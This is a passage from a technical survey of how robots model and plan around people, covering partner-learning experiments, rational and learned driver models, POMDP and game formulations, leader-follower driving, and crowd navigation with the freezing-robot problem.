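Each time the robot takes an action, the person learns the scores in that action's row with a probability that the researchers set at 0.9. From then on, the person gives the best response to that action. In the previous section's terms, the person is a rational agent who starts with the wrong reward function and corrects it one row at a time. They are not copying the robot, which never empties a bottle itself.

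The researchers compared this model with one in which a single robot action can teach the person the whole table of scores, and the robot's best plan over three rounds depends on which model it uses. Under the row-by-row model, the best policy is to reach for both bottles every time and fail on purpose in the first round, so that the person sees what goes wrong. This has an expected score of 0 + 3.6 + 3.96, or 7.56. Under the whole-table model, it seems better to collect one point with the nearer bottle first and try both afterwards, for an expected 8.56. If people learn only the row they have seen, the expected score of the second plan is 1 + 0 + 3.6, or 4.6.

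Sixty people cleared a table with a real robot arm. Average scores were 42% higher with the row-by-row policy, and 52% higher in a version where the experimenter asked people between rounds what they would do next and told the robot. In the 42% comparison, six of the ten people whose robot had started with the nearer bottle did not empty the other bottle in round two. The row-by-row model was also inexact. It assumed that 90% of people would have learned to empty the bottle by round two, but only 73% had. Three of eleven had emptied it in round one, before they had seen the robot fail, because they said there was enough time.

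This result limits the copying model to tasks where the person can tell what the robot's plan requires of them. Someone who feels the robot turn a table clockwise knows to do the same. But a nurse who sees the robot push against a bed with locked wheels has to work out that the wheels need unlocking, and watching the robot fetch a dressing pack will not teach them this. Failing on purpose does little harm with plastic cups, but would be much harder to justify with a patient's bed. In simulations with many more rounds, the advantage of the row-by-row policy shrank because people eventually learned the scores whatever the robot did.

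### Rational and learned models in traffic

Swamy and colleagues compared rational and learned models in a simulated driving task. The robot's car starts in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a simulated human driver behind. The best move is to merge left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't expect the human to slow down waits for them to pass and loses time.

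The rational model, which Swamy and colleagues call a "theory of mind", assumes that the driver knows what the robot is about to do and maximizes a weighted sum of features such as forward progress and distance from other cars. The robot learns only the weights. A "black-box" model instead uses a neural network to predict the driver's movements from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. A "model-free" robot doesn't predict the driver and learns by trial and error which of its own actions earn reward.

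Swamy and colleagues first trained both predictors on a human driving alone. Their predictions were very similar, but the rational model already led the robot to merge in front. Under that model, a driver who prefers to keep their distance will make room when a car moves in ahead of them. The neural network's training data had no examples of a driver reacting to anything, so its predictions barely changed with the robot's plan.

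| Method | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational model | Human driving near a robot at constant speed | Merged in front from the start and improved with data |
| Neural network | The same recordings | Did not learn to merge in front |
| Neural network | The robot's own attempts | Did not improve, because the robot never tried the merge |
| Neural network | Also includes ideal merges | Matched the rational model with about ten times as much data |
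| Model-free | Trial and error, with several orders of magnitude more data | Never came close |

The network trained on the robot's own attempts predicted that the human would not yield, so the robot never merged in front and never collected an example of the human yielding. Any robot that learns from its own cautious behavior can have this problem. Training on ideal merges solved it, but the researchers could produce those merges only because they already knew how the simulated human would respond. Outside a simulation, recordings of people merging in front of each other might serve the same purpose.

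This part of the comparison favoured the rational model as much as possible, because the simulated driver fitted the model's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways, for example by adding a blind spot, a tendency to panic or a determination to stay ahead of the robot. The rational model still did better with little data. With more data, the neural network matched it in most cases but did not outperform it.

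The rational model's success was partly luck. It wrongly predicted that a driver determined to stay ahead would slow down a lot, so the robot, which planned only a short way ahead, merged in front. This earned more reward over the whole drive than waiting would have. That is a poor reason to merge in front of aggressive drivers on a real road. Swamy and colleagues expect that in most settings a neural network with enough of the right data would eventually do better. Their results favour a rational model when data are scarce or the robot is planning something the recordings don't contain. They didn't test any of the methods with real drivers.

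### Training with a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with people. They were concerned about the common practice of training game-playing agents against copies of themselves. In a collaborative game, an agent that counts on a perfect partner may choose a plan that fails badly when the partner makes a mistake, whereas an agent in a competitive game only benefits when its opponent plays worse than expected.

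The researchers trained some agents to play Overcooked with copies of themselves and others with a varied population of agents. They trained a "human-aware" agent with a clone of human players, treating the clone's actions as part of the environment. They then paired every agent with a second clone, which stood in for a person and was trained on recordings they had held back. The agents trained without human data had done very well with agents like themselves, but with the second clone they struggled to score as well as a clone did in their place. The human-aware agent did much better.

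Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the others in three of the five layouts and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way, while the human-aware agent sometimes led and sometimes followed.

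The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' quirks, which a clone can't do. The human-aware agent had trained with a clone, so it had never practised with a partner who adapts and couldn't learn to guide one as the table-carrying robot did.

A clone can also make a robot worse. Carroll and colleagues gave a cloned player to a planning algorithm, which looked for the best sequence of actions to take with that exact clone. The planner got stuck in loops when it played with the held-back clone, and did well only when it played with the clone it had planned for.

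The reason practising with a clone helped is less clear. Clones behave more erratically than trained agents, so the human-aware agent may have benefited simply from practising in a wider range of situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agents trained with a varied population had the same trouble with people. More recent work makes the idea more plausible. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents fail with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked mainly because their training covered too few situations, and concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing this kind of coordination. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with diverse, imperfect partners coordinated well with 40 real people.

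Researchers still use clones of the 2019 players as test partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes training one clone per layout on 9 to 14 of the recorded games and another, used only for evaluation, on 3 to 5. A good score with such a clone is weak evidence of good performance with people, who adapt during a game and vary more than a few recordings can show.

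### Scripts, goals and mixtures

Some habits are simple enough to write down as rules. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write many short programs that might explain a person's recent actions, such as "patrol the room anticlockwise", and then weighted the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program gives the action it predicts a likelihood of $1-\epsilon$ and splits the remaining $\epsilon$ equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. If two programs start out equally likely and only one predicts the next action correctly, that program becomes 45 times as likely as the other.

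One study tested habit-based prediction directly against goal-based prediction by comparing its programs with a method that inferred beliefs and goals and another that used behaviour cloning. Ten people acted out ten scripts in a grid world, and the programs predicted their next moves more accurately than either method and about as well as 25 people who made the same predictions. The programs beat the human predictors on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down, but did much worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

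The test suited the programs because its participants were asked to follow scripts. The programs also predicted the actions of goal-directed agents in a household simulator better than the other methods did, but these agents were language models, not people. In the simulator, forcing the programs into a rigid sequence of states made them significantly less accurate. Jha and colleagues suggest that traditional goal inference may suit such settings better, and that future systems could learn when to treat someone as following a routine and when to look for a goal. A robot in the corridor would need both approaches, since a nurse's hand-washing is routine but the reason for their visit is not.

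Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, combine imitation and rational choice in a single prediction. They first use imitation learning to find out how each person tends to move, ignoring everyone else. This gives a policy $\bar\pi_j$ for person $j$. They then assume that each person adjusts this policy to the others by minimizing

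$$J_j = \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j,\pi_k}[\ell] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_j \,\|\, \bar\pi_j)$$

The first term is the average cost $\ell$ of interacting with each of the other people, for example by coming too close. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adjusted policy $\pi_j$ departs from the person's usual way of moving. The predicted policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can lower their own cost by changing only their own policy. Since $\ell$ is unknown, a neural network learns it by finding the cost whose equilibrium makes the recorded movements most likely. This is called an inverse game because it works backwards from people's behaviour to their costs.

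Sun and Murphey tested the method on five simulated agents crossing a shared space. After 50 demonstrations, a robot using it kept a safer distance than one using imitation alone, was no less efficient, and performed about as well as the policy that had generated the demonstrations. That policy came from a program for solving games, so the simulated agents already behaved much as the method assumes. People meeting a robot for the first time may not have reached an equilibrium with it.

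## One planner or two players: POMDPs and games

A forecast of the nurse's next step is only useful once the robot builds it into a plan. The robot can treat the planning problem as a POMDP, with the nurse's behaviour as a set of known probabilities, or as a game, in which the nurse's choices depend on what they expect the robot to do. A game is closer to what happens in a corridor but much harder to solve, so most working systems use a simplified game.

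### The general game

The two rewards in Dragan's account define a game. The state $s$ covers the world, the robot and the person, and both parties act at every step:

$$r_R(s, a_R, a_H; \theta_R) \qquad r_H(s, a_R, a_H; \theta_H)$$

Besides $\theta_H$, the hidden part of the person's reward, there is now $\theta_R$, the part of the robot's reward that the person may not know. Each player tries to maximize their own total reward over the task.

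Suppose the robot and the nurse reach the supply room door at the same moment from opposite sides. Only one can pass at a time, and each can go or wait. The table shows how many seconds each would lose, using invented numbers.

| | Nurse goes | Nurse waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | Both lose 10 | Robot loses 0, nurse loses 2 |
| Robot waits | Robot loses 2, nurse loses 0 | Both lose 4 |

To predict the nurse, the robot could assume that both of them solve this game and play a Nash equilibrium, but it couldn't tell from the table which of the game's three equilibria the nurse has in mind. In one, the robot goes and the nurse waits, and in another they do the reverse. In the third, each goes with probability one third and loses 3.3 seconds on average.

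Dragan argues against simply solving the game because doing so takes too much computing time, fits poorly with how people decide, and usually yields many equilibria when the two rewards differ. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* points out that giving both players the same reward does not remove this ambiguity. If the robot and the nurse were both trying to minimize their combined delay, that delay would be two seconds whoever went first, so they would still need a nod or a light to settle the order.

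### Reducing the game to a POMDP

The robot can avoid the search for an equilibrium by deciding in advance how the person chooses. Let $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$ be the human model, where $\theta$ is the person's hidden type, such as their goal or how much of a hurry they are in. The robot averages over the person's possible actions, weighting each by its probability under the model, and adds the type to the hidden part of the state. The new transition probabilities are

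$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a_R) = T(\theta' \mid \theta) \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\, P(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H)$$

where $T$ gives the chance that the person's type changes between steps. The robot averages its reward over the person's actions in the same way.

Suppose that a nurse in a hurry waits at the door with probability 0.2 and any other nurse waits with probability 0.9. If the robot goes, it gets through within a second with probability 0.95 when the nurse waits and 0.05 when they don't. For a nurse in a hurry, the robot's chance of getting through is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.23. For any other nurse it is 0.86. These two numbers represent the nurse's decision in the transition model, and the robot has to keep a belief about whether the nurse is in a hurry. It can use any POMDP solver on the resulting model.

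The reduction is exact if the person's way of choosing doesn't depend on the robot. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2024), in *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games*, call such a person oblivious. One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who switches at random among four known policies. A player who works out that the current policy favours rock can expect to win more often than they lose by playing paper, whereas they can expect at best to break even against an opponent who plays to win.

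Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also learned models of human tasks from recordings of furniture assembly and from the sequences of tools that surgeons used in 25 cataract operations. The system earned a reward for correctly predicting the next tool or action, which a robot assistant could then prepare for. It was right up to 40% of the time, with more than 30 options. It is reasonable to assume that a surgeon absorbed in an operation is oblivious to the robot, but that assumption may no longer hold once the robot offers the wrong instrument.

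### When the person responds to the plan

A POMDP can handle some people who react to the robot, as well as oblivious people, who take no notice of it. If the nurse slows down whenever the robot is within two metres, the human model can include this reaction because the distance is already in the state. If the nurse reacts to what the robot did earlier, the state has to contain that history, which grows with every step. The bounded-memory model from the table-carrying study limits this growth by keeping only the last $k$ steps. Even so, a robot with five possible actions and $k = 3$ has 125 recent action sequences to consider for every physical situation.

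The reduction fails when the person responds to the robot's policy, that is, to what they expect it to do in situations that haven't come up yet. The robot uses the human model to compute its plan, but the model then depends on that plan.

Suppose the robot has always waited at the door. The nurses have learned this, so recordings show them going first 95% of the time. Using these recordings to plan, the robot expects to lose 9.5 seconds by going and 2.1 by waiting, so it keeps waiting. If it had always gone first, the recordings would show nurses waiting 95% of the time. It would then expect to lose 0.5 seconds by going and 3.9 by waiting, so it would keep going. Either set of recordings supports the policy that produced it. If the designers switched a robot from always waiting to going first, its human model would be badly wrong until the nurses learned of the change.

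Drivers seem to respond differently to cars with different policies. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, recorded people in a driving simulator with an automated car that yielded, one that did not yield, and one that responded to the driver. They fitted a linear rule for the driver's acceleration based on the state of both cars, and found that drivers' responses differed significantly between the three. A rule fitted to people who met a yielding car may therefore be wrong for a car that doesn't yield. Part of the difference could come from the linear fit, since the three cars probably led drivers into different situations, and a linear fit may approximate the same nonlinear rule differently in each.

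### Models with more than one decision-maker

If the robot cannot treat the person's policy as fixed, it needs a model in which the person also makes decisions. Which model to use depends on whose rewards count, what each party can see, and how the robot expects the person to choose.

| Model | Rewards | What each party sees | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | The robot's only | The robot sees part of the state | Follows a fixed policy that may depend on a hidden type |
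| Fully observable stochastic game | May differ | Everything | Chooses strategically |
| Partially observable stochastic game | May differ | Separate observations | Chooses strategically on the basis of what they have seen |
| Dec-POMDP | One shared reward | Separate observations | Carries out their part of a joint policy |
| Interactive POMDP | May differ | Separate observations | Has beliefs of their own, including beliefs about the robot |
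| Leader–follower game | May differ | The follower knows the leader's plan | Gives the best response to the robot's plan, if the robot leads |

Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, use a fully observable game for a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks while a person may move them. Some earlier planners treated the person as a source of random events, ignoring the person's aims. Others planned for the worst the person could do, and often found no plan that was sure to work. The designers of these worst-case planners therefore capped the number of times the person could interfere. With a cap of 30, the robot would act after the thirtieth interference as though there would never be another, even though it had good reason to expect more. Muvvala and colleagues instead limit the ratio of human to robot moves, or give the person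 a probability of stepping back. Their robot can also treat a tidying job as finished only when the person agrees that it is. However, the game has no hidden state, so it would not suit a robot that can't see round a corner.

A partially observable stochastic game gives each party its own observations. If the parties share one reward, the game is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Suppose the nurse, beside the bed, can see that its wheels are locked, while the robot, further down the corridor, can see a trolley coming. A solution to the Dec-POMDP is a pair of policies, prepared in advance, that specify what each should do after anything they might see. This works well for two robots running the same software. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, doubt that it suits people, who may not follow a policy faithfully even if someone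 could assign them one.

Jiang and Odom prefer the interactive POMDP, which takes the robot's point of view and adds possible models of the person to the hidden state. A model can include the person's preferences and abilities, and their beliefs about the robot. The difficulty is that those beliefs may concern the robot's beliefs about the person, and so on without end.

The number of possible beliefs grows quickly with each level of nesting. Suppose the nurse is unsure whether the robot will go or wait, and the robot rounds the nurse's probability to the nearest tenth. The nurse then has 11 possible beliefs. The robot's own belief is a distribution over those 11, and if its probabilities are also in tenths, there are 184,756 possibilities. If the nurse has a belief about that belief, again in tenths, there are more than $10^{46}$, so any practical system has to stop after a level or two.

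Jiang and Odom avoid the nesting in search and rescue, where an operator steers a robot from a distance. The operator's commands pass through the robot, so it can observe what they want to do and doesn't have to model what they believe. It then decides whether to follow the command, take over or hand back control. It might take over, for example, if the operator has spent too long searching one area. The nurse in the corridor doesn't send the robot commands, so the robot can't use this shortcut there.

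### Planning through a driver's response

A leader–follower game avoids both the nesting and the choice between equilibria by putting the players in order. The leader commits to a plan, and the follower chooses the best response to it. At the supply room door, a robot that leads will go first, because it expects the nurse to wait.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied this idea to driving. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, describes the work as a two-player leader–follower game. Cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. Dragan, who worked on the study, says that this could leave a car unable to join a motorway or stuck at a four-way stop. Sadigh and colleagues' car instead predicts how the driver would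 respond to each plan it might carry out. If $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ are the sequences of actions that the car and the driver will take over the next few moments, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards, the car solves

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)), \qquad \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

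The researchers estimated $R_H$ beforehand using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain recorded driving. The car takes the first action in its plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again.

Each candidate plan contains a second optimisation, the driver's, and solving it from scratch every time would be slow. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes a method that works close to real time. At the driver's best response, a small change in their own actions no longer improves $R_H$, so its derivative with respect to $\mathbf{u}_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the rate at which the best response shifts when the car changes its plan:

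$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

For instance, let $n$ be how far the car edges into the next lane and $h$ how much the driver in that lane slows down, with $R_H = -h^2 - (n-h)^2$. The driver dislikes slowing down but also dislikes slowing down too little for the car's move. The second derivatives are −4 and 2, so the formula gives 0.5, and the driver slows by half a unit for each extra unit the car edges over. The car uses this rate to improve its plan step by step. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle in effect sets the rate to zero, so its plan doesn't account for the gap that edging over could open.

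The car merged in front of a driver, predicting that they would brake, whereas the obstacle-avoiding version merged behind. It also blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to the third. At an intersection where its reward was higher if the other driver went first, it backed up slightly, which encouraged them to go. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them as signals.

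Dragan reports that in a user study in a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward with this method than when it treated people as obstacles. This supports the claim that a car can influence drivers, but the car's reward is a poor guide to whether the other drivers were content to make room. The method also requires the driver to anticipate the car, because the best response $\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)$ depends on the car's whole planned path, including parts that it hasn't driven yet. An attentive driver can probably guess these over a second or two, but someone looking at their phone can't.

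### Working out who leads

If the nurse at the door also expects to lead, both go and both lose ten seconds, so the robot needs to know which role the nurse has taken. If $q$ is the probability that the nurse goes, the robot loses $10q$ seconds on average by going and $4 - 2q$ by waiting. It should therefore go only if $q$ is below one third.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes an automated car that infers whether a human driver at an intersection is acting as a leader or a follower. A follower picks the plan that does best if the other car makes things as difficult as possible. A leader assumes that the other driver is a follower and plans accordingly. Both drivers can be leaders at once, or both followers. At each step, the car predicts where the driver would be in each role and raises the probability of the role whose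 prediction was closer. For example, if the leader prediction is exactly right, the follower prediction is a metre off, and the error has a standard deviation of half a metre, the odds that the driver is leading go up by a factor of about 7.4.

Drivers can also change roles. A driver who thinks the car is leading switches to following with probability $p_a$, and likewise switches to leading if they think the car is following. The car can therefore try to get the driver to follow by moving like a leader early on. It plans five seconds ahead with four branches, one for each combination of the driver's role now and their role a little later. It rejects any plan with more than a 2% chance of bringing the cars too close together.

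He and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Both cars started about 20 metres from the intersection at about 4 metres per second.

| Driver's starting role | Actual $p_a$ | $p_a$ the car assumes | Automated car arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | Car does not plan to persuade | 0% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
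| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

The sharp drop between 0.98 and 0.95 comes from the safety rule. If the car estimates a 5% chance that the driver will keep leading, pushing ahead would exceed its 2% limit on risk, so it gives way. Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch did much less harm to the car's results, and there were no collisions in any setting. However, the table counts only who arrived first, which rewards overconfidence. When the car assumed a $p_a$ of 1.00 but the actual value was 0.30, it misjudged its own risk and relied on replanning to stay safe.

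The simulated driver was a program that used the same leader–follower model as the car's predictions, so the results do not show whether real drivers can be persuaded this way. Each time it planned, the car also assumed that the driver had no opinion yet about the car's role, although a real driver would remember the last few seconds. He and colleagues list tests with people as future work.

### Complexity and shortcuts

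Some of these models are much harder to solve than others. In Muvvala and colleagues' game, players take turns, see everything and try to reach or prevent a certain outcome. The problem of solving it is in the class NP ∩ coNP, so the right answer, whether yes or no, always has a short proof, although nobody knows a fast method for finding the answer in every case. Solving a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues note, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly.

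A Dec-POMDP is harder to solve than a POMDP when both run for a fixed number of steps. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, a four-step policy must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, which allows about 14 million policies for one agent and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ pairs of policies for two. A POMDP agent can sum up everything it has seen in one belief about the state, but a Dec-POMDP agent must also allow for what its partner may have seen, because the partner will act on that. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the fixed-length problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly. A partially observable stochastic game is at least as hard in general, because the Dec-POMDP is a special case of it.

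These results describe worst cases, and small problems can still be easy. The table-carrying robot could plan with its full belief because its task had only a few discrete states, but a robot in a real corridor has to approximate.

**Online tree search** plans only from the robot's current belief. One such method, POMCP, draws possible states from that belief, simulates what might follow each action, and uses the average rewards to choose an action. The robot acts, updates its belief and searches again. This saves it from preparing for situations that never arise, but it may overlook rare ones that matter. If someone has a 1% chance of backing out of the supply room with a trolley, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 simulations of driving past the door will include it.

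Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues **compress the belief** by replacing the endless range of possible beliefs with a machine with a limited number of states, each standing for one belief. For rock-paper-scissors, 11 states were enough to keep the stored belief within a distance of 0.25 of the exact one, measured by adding up the differences in probability. They prove that the reward lost is at most proportional to the allowed distance. The guarantee covers only oblivious opponents, and their algorithm can fail to find a suitable machine if the opponent rarely changes policy.

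**Hindsight optimisation** solves the problem separately for each possible goal, as though the robot knew the goal, and then averages the results. Javdani and colleagues used it in 2015 for robots that share control with a person. It is fast because problems with a known goal are much easier, but it assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is.

Suppose a nurse wants either dressings or gloves, with equal probability. The robot receives a reward of 10 for fetching the right item and −10 for the wrong one. Asking has a reward of −2 and reveals which item the nurse wants, while waiting has a reward of −1 and reveals nothing. The robot should ask, for an expected value of 8, since fetching an item at random is worth 0 on average. Under hindsight optimisation, waiting appears to be worth 9, because the robot assumes that it will know the answer at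 the next step. It therefore waits, makes the same calculation at the next step and waits again. The error matters less when the person keeps supplying evidence without being asked, as someone steering a robot arm with a joystick does.

**Separating estimation from planning** is simpler still. The robot takes its current best estimate of the person and plans as if it were true. Sadigh points out that this gives up the POMDP's ability to gather information on purpose. In the driving work, she and her colleagues restored it by adding a term to the car's reward:

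$$r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief, a measure of how uncertain the car is about the driver, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the car's own goal. If the car initially considers an attentive and a distracted driver equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If a small move towards the driver's lane leaves it 90% sure which type the driver is, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the car's reward for reducing its uncertainty is 0.53.

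*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that testing drivers this way worked significantly better than passive observation for estimating what a driver is like. At an intersection, the car inched forward to find out whether it could go. But the entropy term rewards any reduction in uncertainty, whether or not the car needs the information. In a full POMDP solution, information counts only if it improves later decisions. If $\lambda$ were too low, a car would keep testing drivers after it had learned enough to get past them safely.

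## Avoiding the person

Designers can make an avoiding robot take account of people in two ways. They can subtract a penalty for interference from its reward, so that it will make a nurse wait briefly if this saves it a long detour. Or they can impose a constraint that rules out any plan bringing the robot too close to someone, however much time the plan would save. A constraint gives people stronger protection, but it can leave the robot with no permitted plan.

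To avoid people, a robot has to predict where they will be. The simplest robots treat a person as a moving obstacle. Others infer where the person is going, and some also predict that the person will make way for the robot.

### A moving obstacle

The simplest forecast is that the nurse will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Its error grows with time. Suppose the robot's estimate of the nurse's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. After one second, the strip of floor that contains the nurse with 95% probability is about 1.2 metres wide. After four seconds, it is 4.7 metres wide, wider than most corridors.

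Many robots plan as if the floor that is free now will stay free, and make a new plan when someone walks onto it. *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces* (Lo, Fernandez and colleagues) points out that successive plans can then contradict each other, which makes the robot's movements inefficient and awkward to deal with. Such a robot may also give up on a route too early. *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* (Lo, Alkoby and Stone) gives the example of a stream of people that blocks the way now but will have opened up by the time the robot gets there.

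This forecast also leaves out people the robot hasn't seen. *Watch out! There may be a Human* (2022) adds a constraint to a navigation planner to account for people hidden from the robot's view. At a blind corner, such a constraint mostly affects speed. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs one second and half a metre to stop. A nurse walking towards it covers about 1.4 metres in that second, so the robot must see the nurse from at least 1.9 metres away. At half the speed, about 0.8 metres is enough. The robot should therefore slow down before the corner even if there is probably nobody behind it.

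### A person with a destination

People crossing a room are usually going somewhere, so a robot that can list their likely destinations can narrow its forecast of their paths. Ziebart and colleagues did this in 2009 for a mobile robot indoors. According to *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, by Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, the robot predicts people's paths from the places they may be walking to. It then builds a map that changes over time, with high penalties where people are likely to be, and uses it to plan its route.

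Unlike the map, a POMDP accounts for what the robot will learn on the way, which can change the best action. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the nurse will turn into the supply room, across the robot's path. If the robot drives on and the nurse turns, resolving the conflict takes 8 seconds. Slowing down takes 1.5 seconds and lets the robot see which way the nurse is going. Driving on has an expected delay of 2.4 seconds, so the robot should slow down. It should drive on only when the chance of a turn is below 19%.

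Bandyopadhyay and colleagues built pedestrians' intentions into a planner of this kind in 2012. In 2015, Bai and colleagues drove a robotic golf cart among pedestrians using an online POMDP planner that made a new plan about three times a second. Gupta and colleagues' 2026 planner still has the same basic structure, in which positions are visible and goals are hidden.

In *Social Navigation Planning Based on People's Awareness of Robots*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead treated whether each person has noticed the robot as the hidden quantity. They reasoned that people who haven't noticed the robot are the hardest to predict, so it should stay further away from them. The robot's camera tracks people's eyes. If someone looks at the robot for more than five seconds, a threshold the researchers chose by trial and error, the robot treats that person as aware and accepts a smaller gap. At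 each step it can go on or wait, and if it has been stuck for some time it looks for another route.

In 25 simulated scenarios with three or four pedestrians, the robot took an average of about 21 steps to cover a route that needed at least 14. It kept about 37% further from people who were unaware of it than from people who were aware. The planner therefore worked as intended, since Kim and colleagues had given it two different distances to keep. They also set each simulated person's awareness by hand, so the simulations did not test the eye tracking. The robot needed five seconds to classify a person as aware, but it could sense people only up to five metres ahead. A nurse covers that distance in less than four seconds, so an approaching nurse would reach the robot before it could classify them as aware. Kim and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but left an evaluation by the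 people around it to future work.

### The freezing-robot argument

Better forecasts of each person's path may still not get a robot through a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what they called the freezing robot problem, which follows from four premises:

1. The robot predicts each person's path separately, from how that person has been moving, and leaves out the effect of its own movements.
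2. Each prediction becomes less certain the further ahead the robot looks.
3. The robot rejects any path on which a collision is too likely.
4. In a dense enough crowd, the places where people might be cover every way forward.

The robot then stops, or swerves about unnecessarily, although people walk through such crowds all the time.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. The second premise still seems the one to challenge, and some researchers did so by building more accurate models of how individuals move. Others held the assumed error at a small constant value, because the robot would soon observe everyone again and replan. Trautman agrees that this works in sparse crowds.

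Suppose two nurses walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each takes up 60 centimetres, with 40 centimetres between them and 40 between each nurse and the nearest wall. A robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through any of these gaps, however good its forecast is. But if each nurse moves 20 centimetres towards the wall, the middle gap grows to 80 centimetres and the robot can pass. In one of Trautman's runs in a cafeteria, a robot that didn't expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

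If the nurses would move apart for an approaching robot, even a "perfect" forecast that they will walk straight on is correct only while the robot stays back. The argument's first premise is wrong because it treats people as oblivious to the robot. Trautman and Krause slightly overstate their case in claiming that uncertainty has little to do with freezing. Growing uncertainty in the predictions can stop a robot by itself, as Trautman's own illustrations show, but removing that uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot will move.

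### Predicting that people will make way

Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's. If $f_R$ is the robot's path and $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ are the paths of the people around it, then

$$p(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n) \propto \psi(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n)\; p(f_R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i)$$

Each $p(f_i)$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths, and describes how that person would walk if nobody else were there. The factor $\psi$ is small when any two paths come close together, which makes near-collisions improbable. The robot finds a likely combination of paths and follows its own path from that combination. A later version also includes several possible goals for each person.

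Suppose a robot and a nurse would each, if alone, keep to the middle of a corridor with probability 0.8 and to their own side with probability 0.2. They get in each other's way only if both keep to the middle, so let $\psi$ be 0.01 for that combination and 1 for the others. If the robot keeps to the middle, the chance that the nurse moves aside rises from 20% to 96%, so the robot can drive on. However, this rise comes entirely from the assumption that collisions are rare. The robot would compute the same 96% for a nurse who was reading a chart and hadn't seen the robot.

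In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. Trautman reports that the version with several goals performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot, at densities close to one person per square metre. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. The results are strong for a real crowd, but overhead cameras tracked the pedestrians, so the robot did not have to deal with people it couldn't see.

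### How people behave around robots

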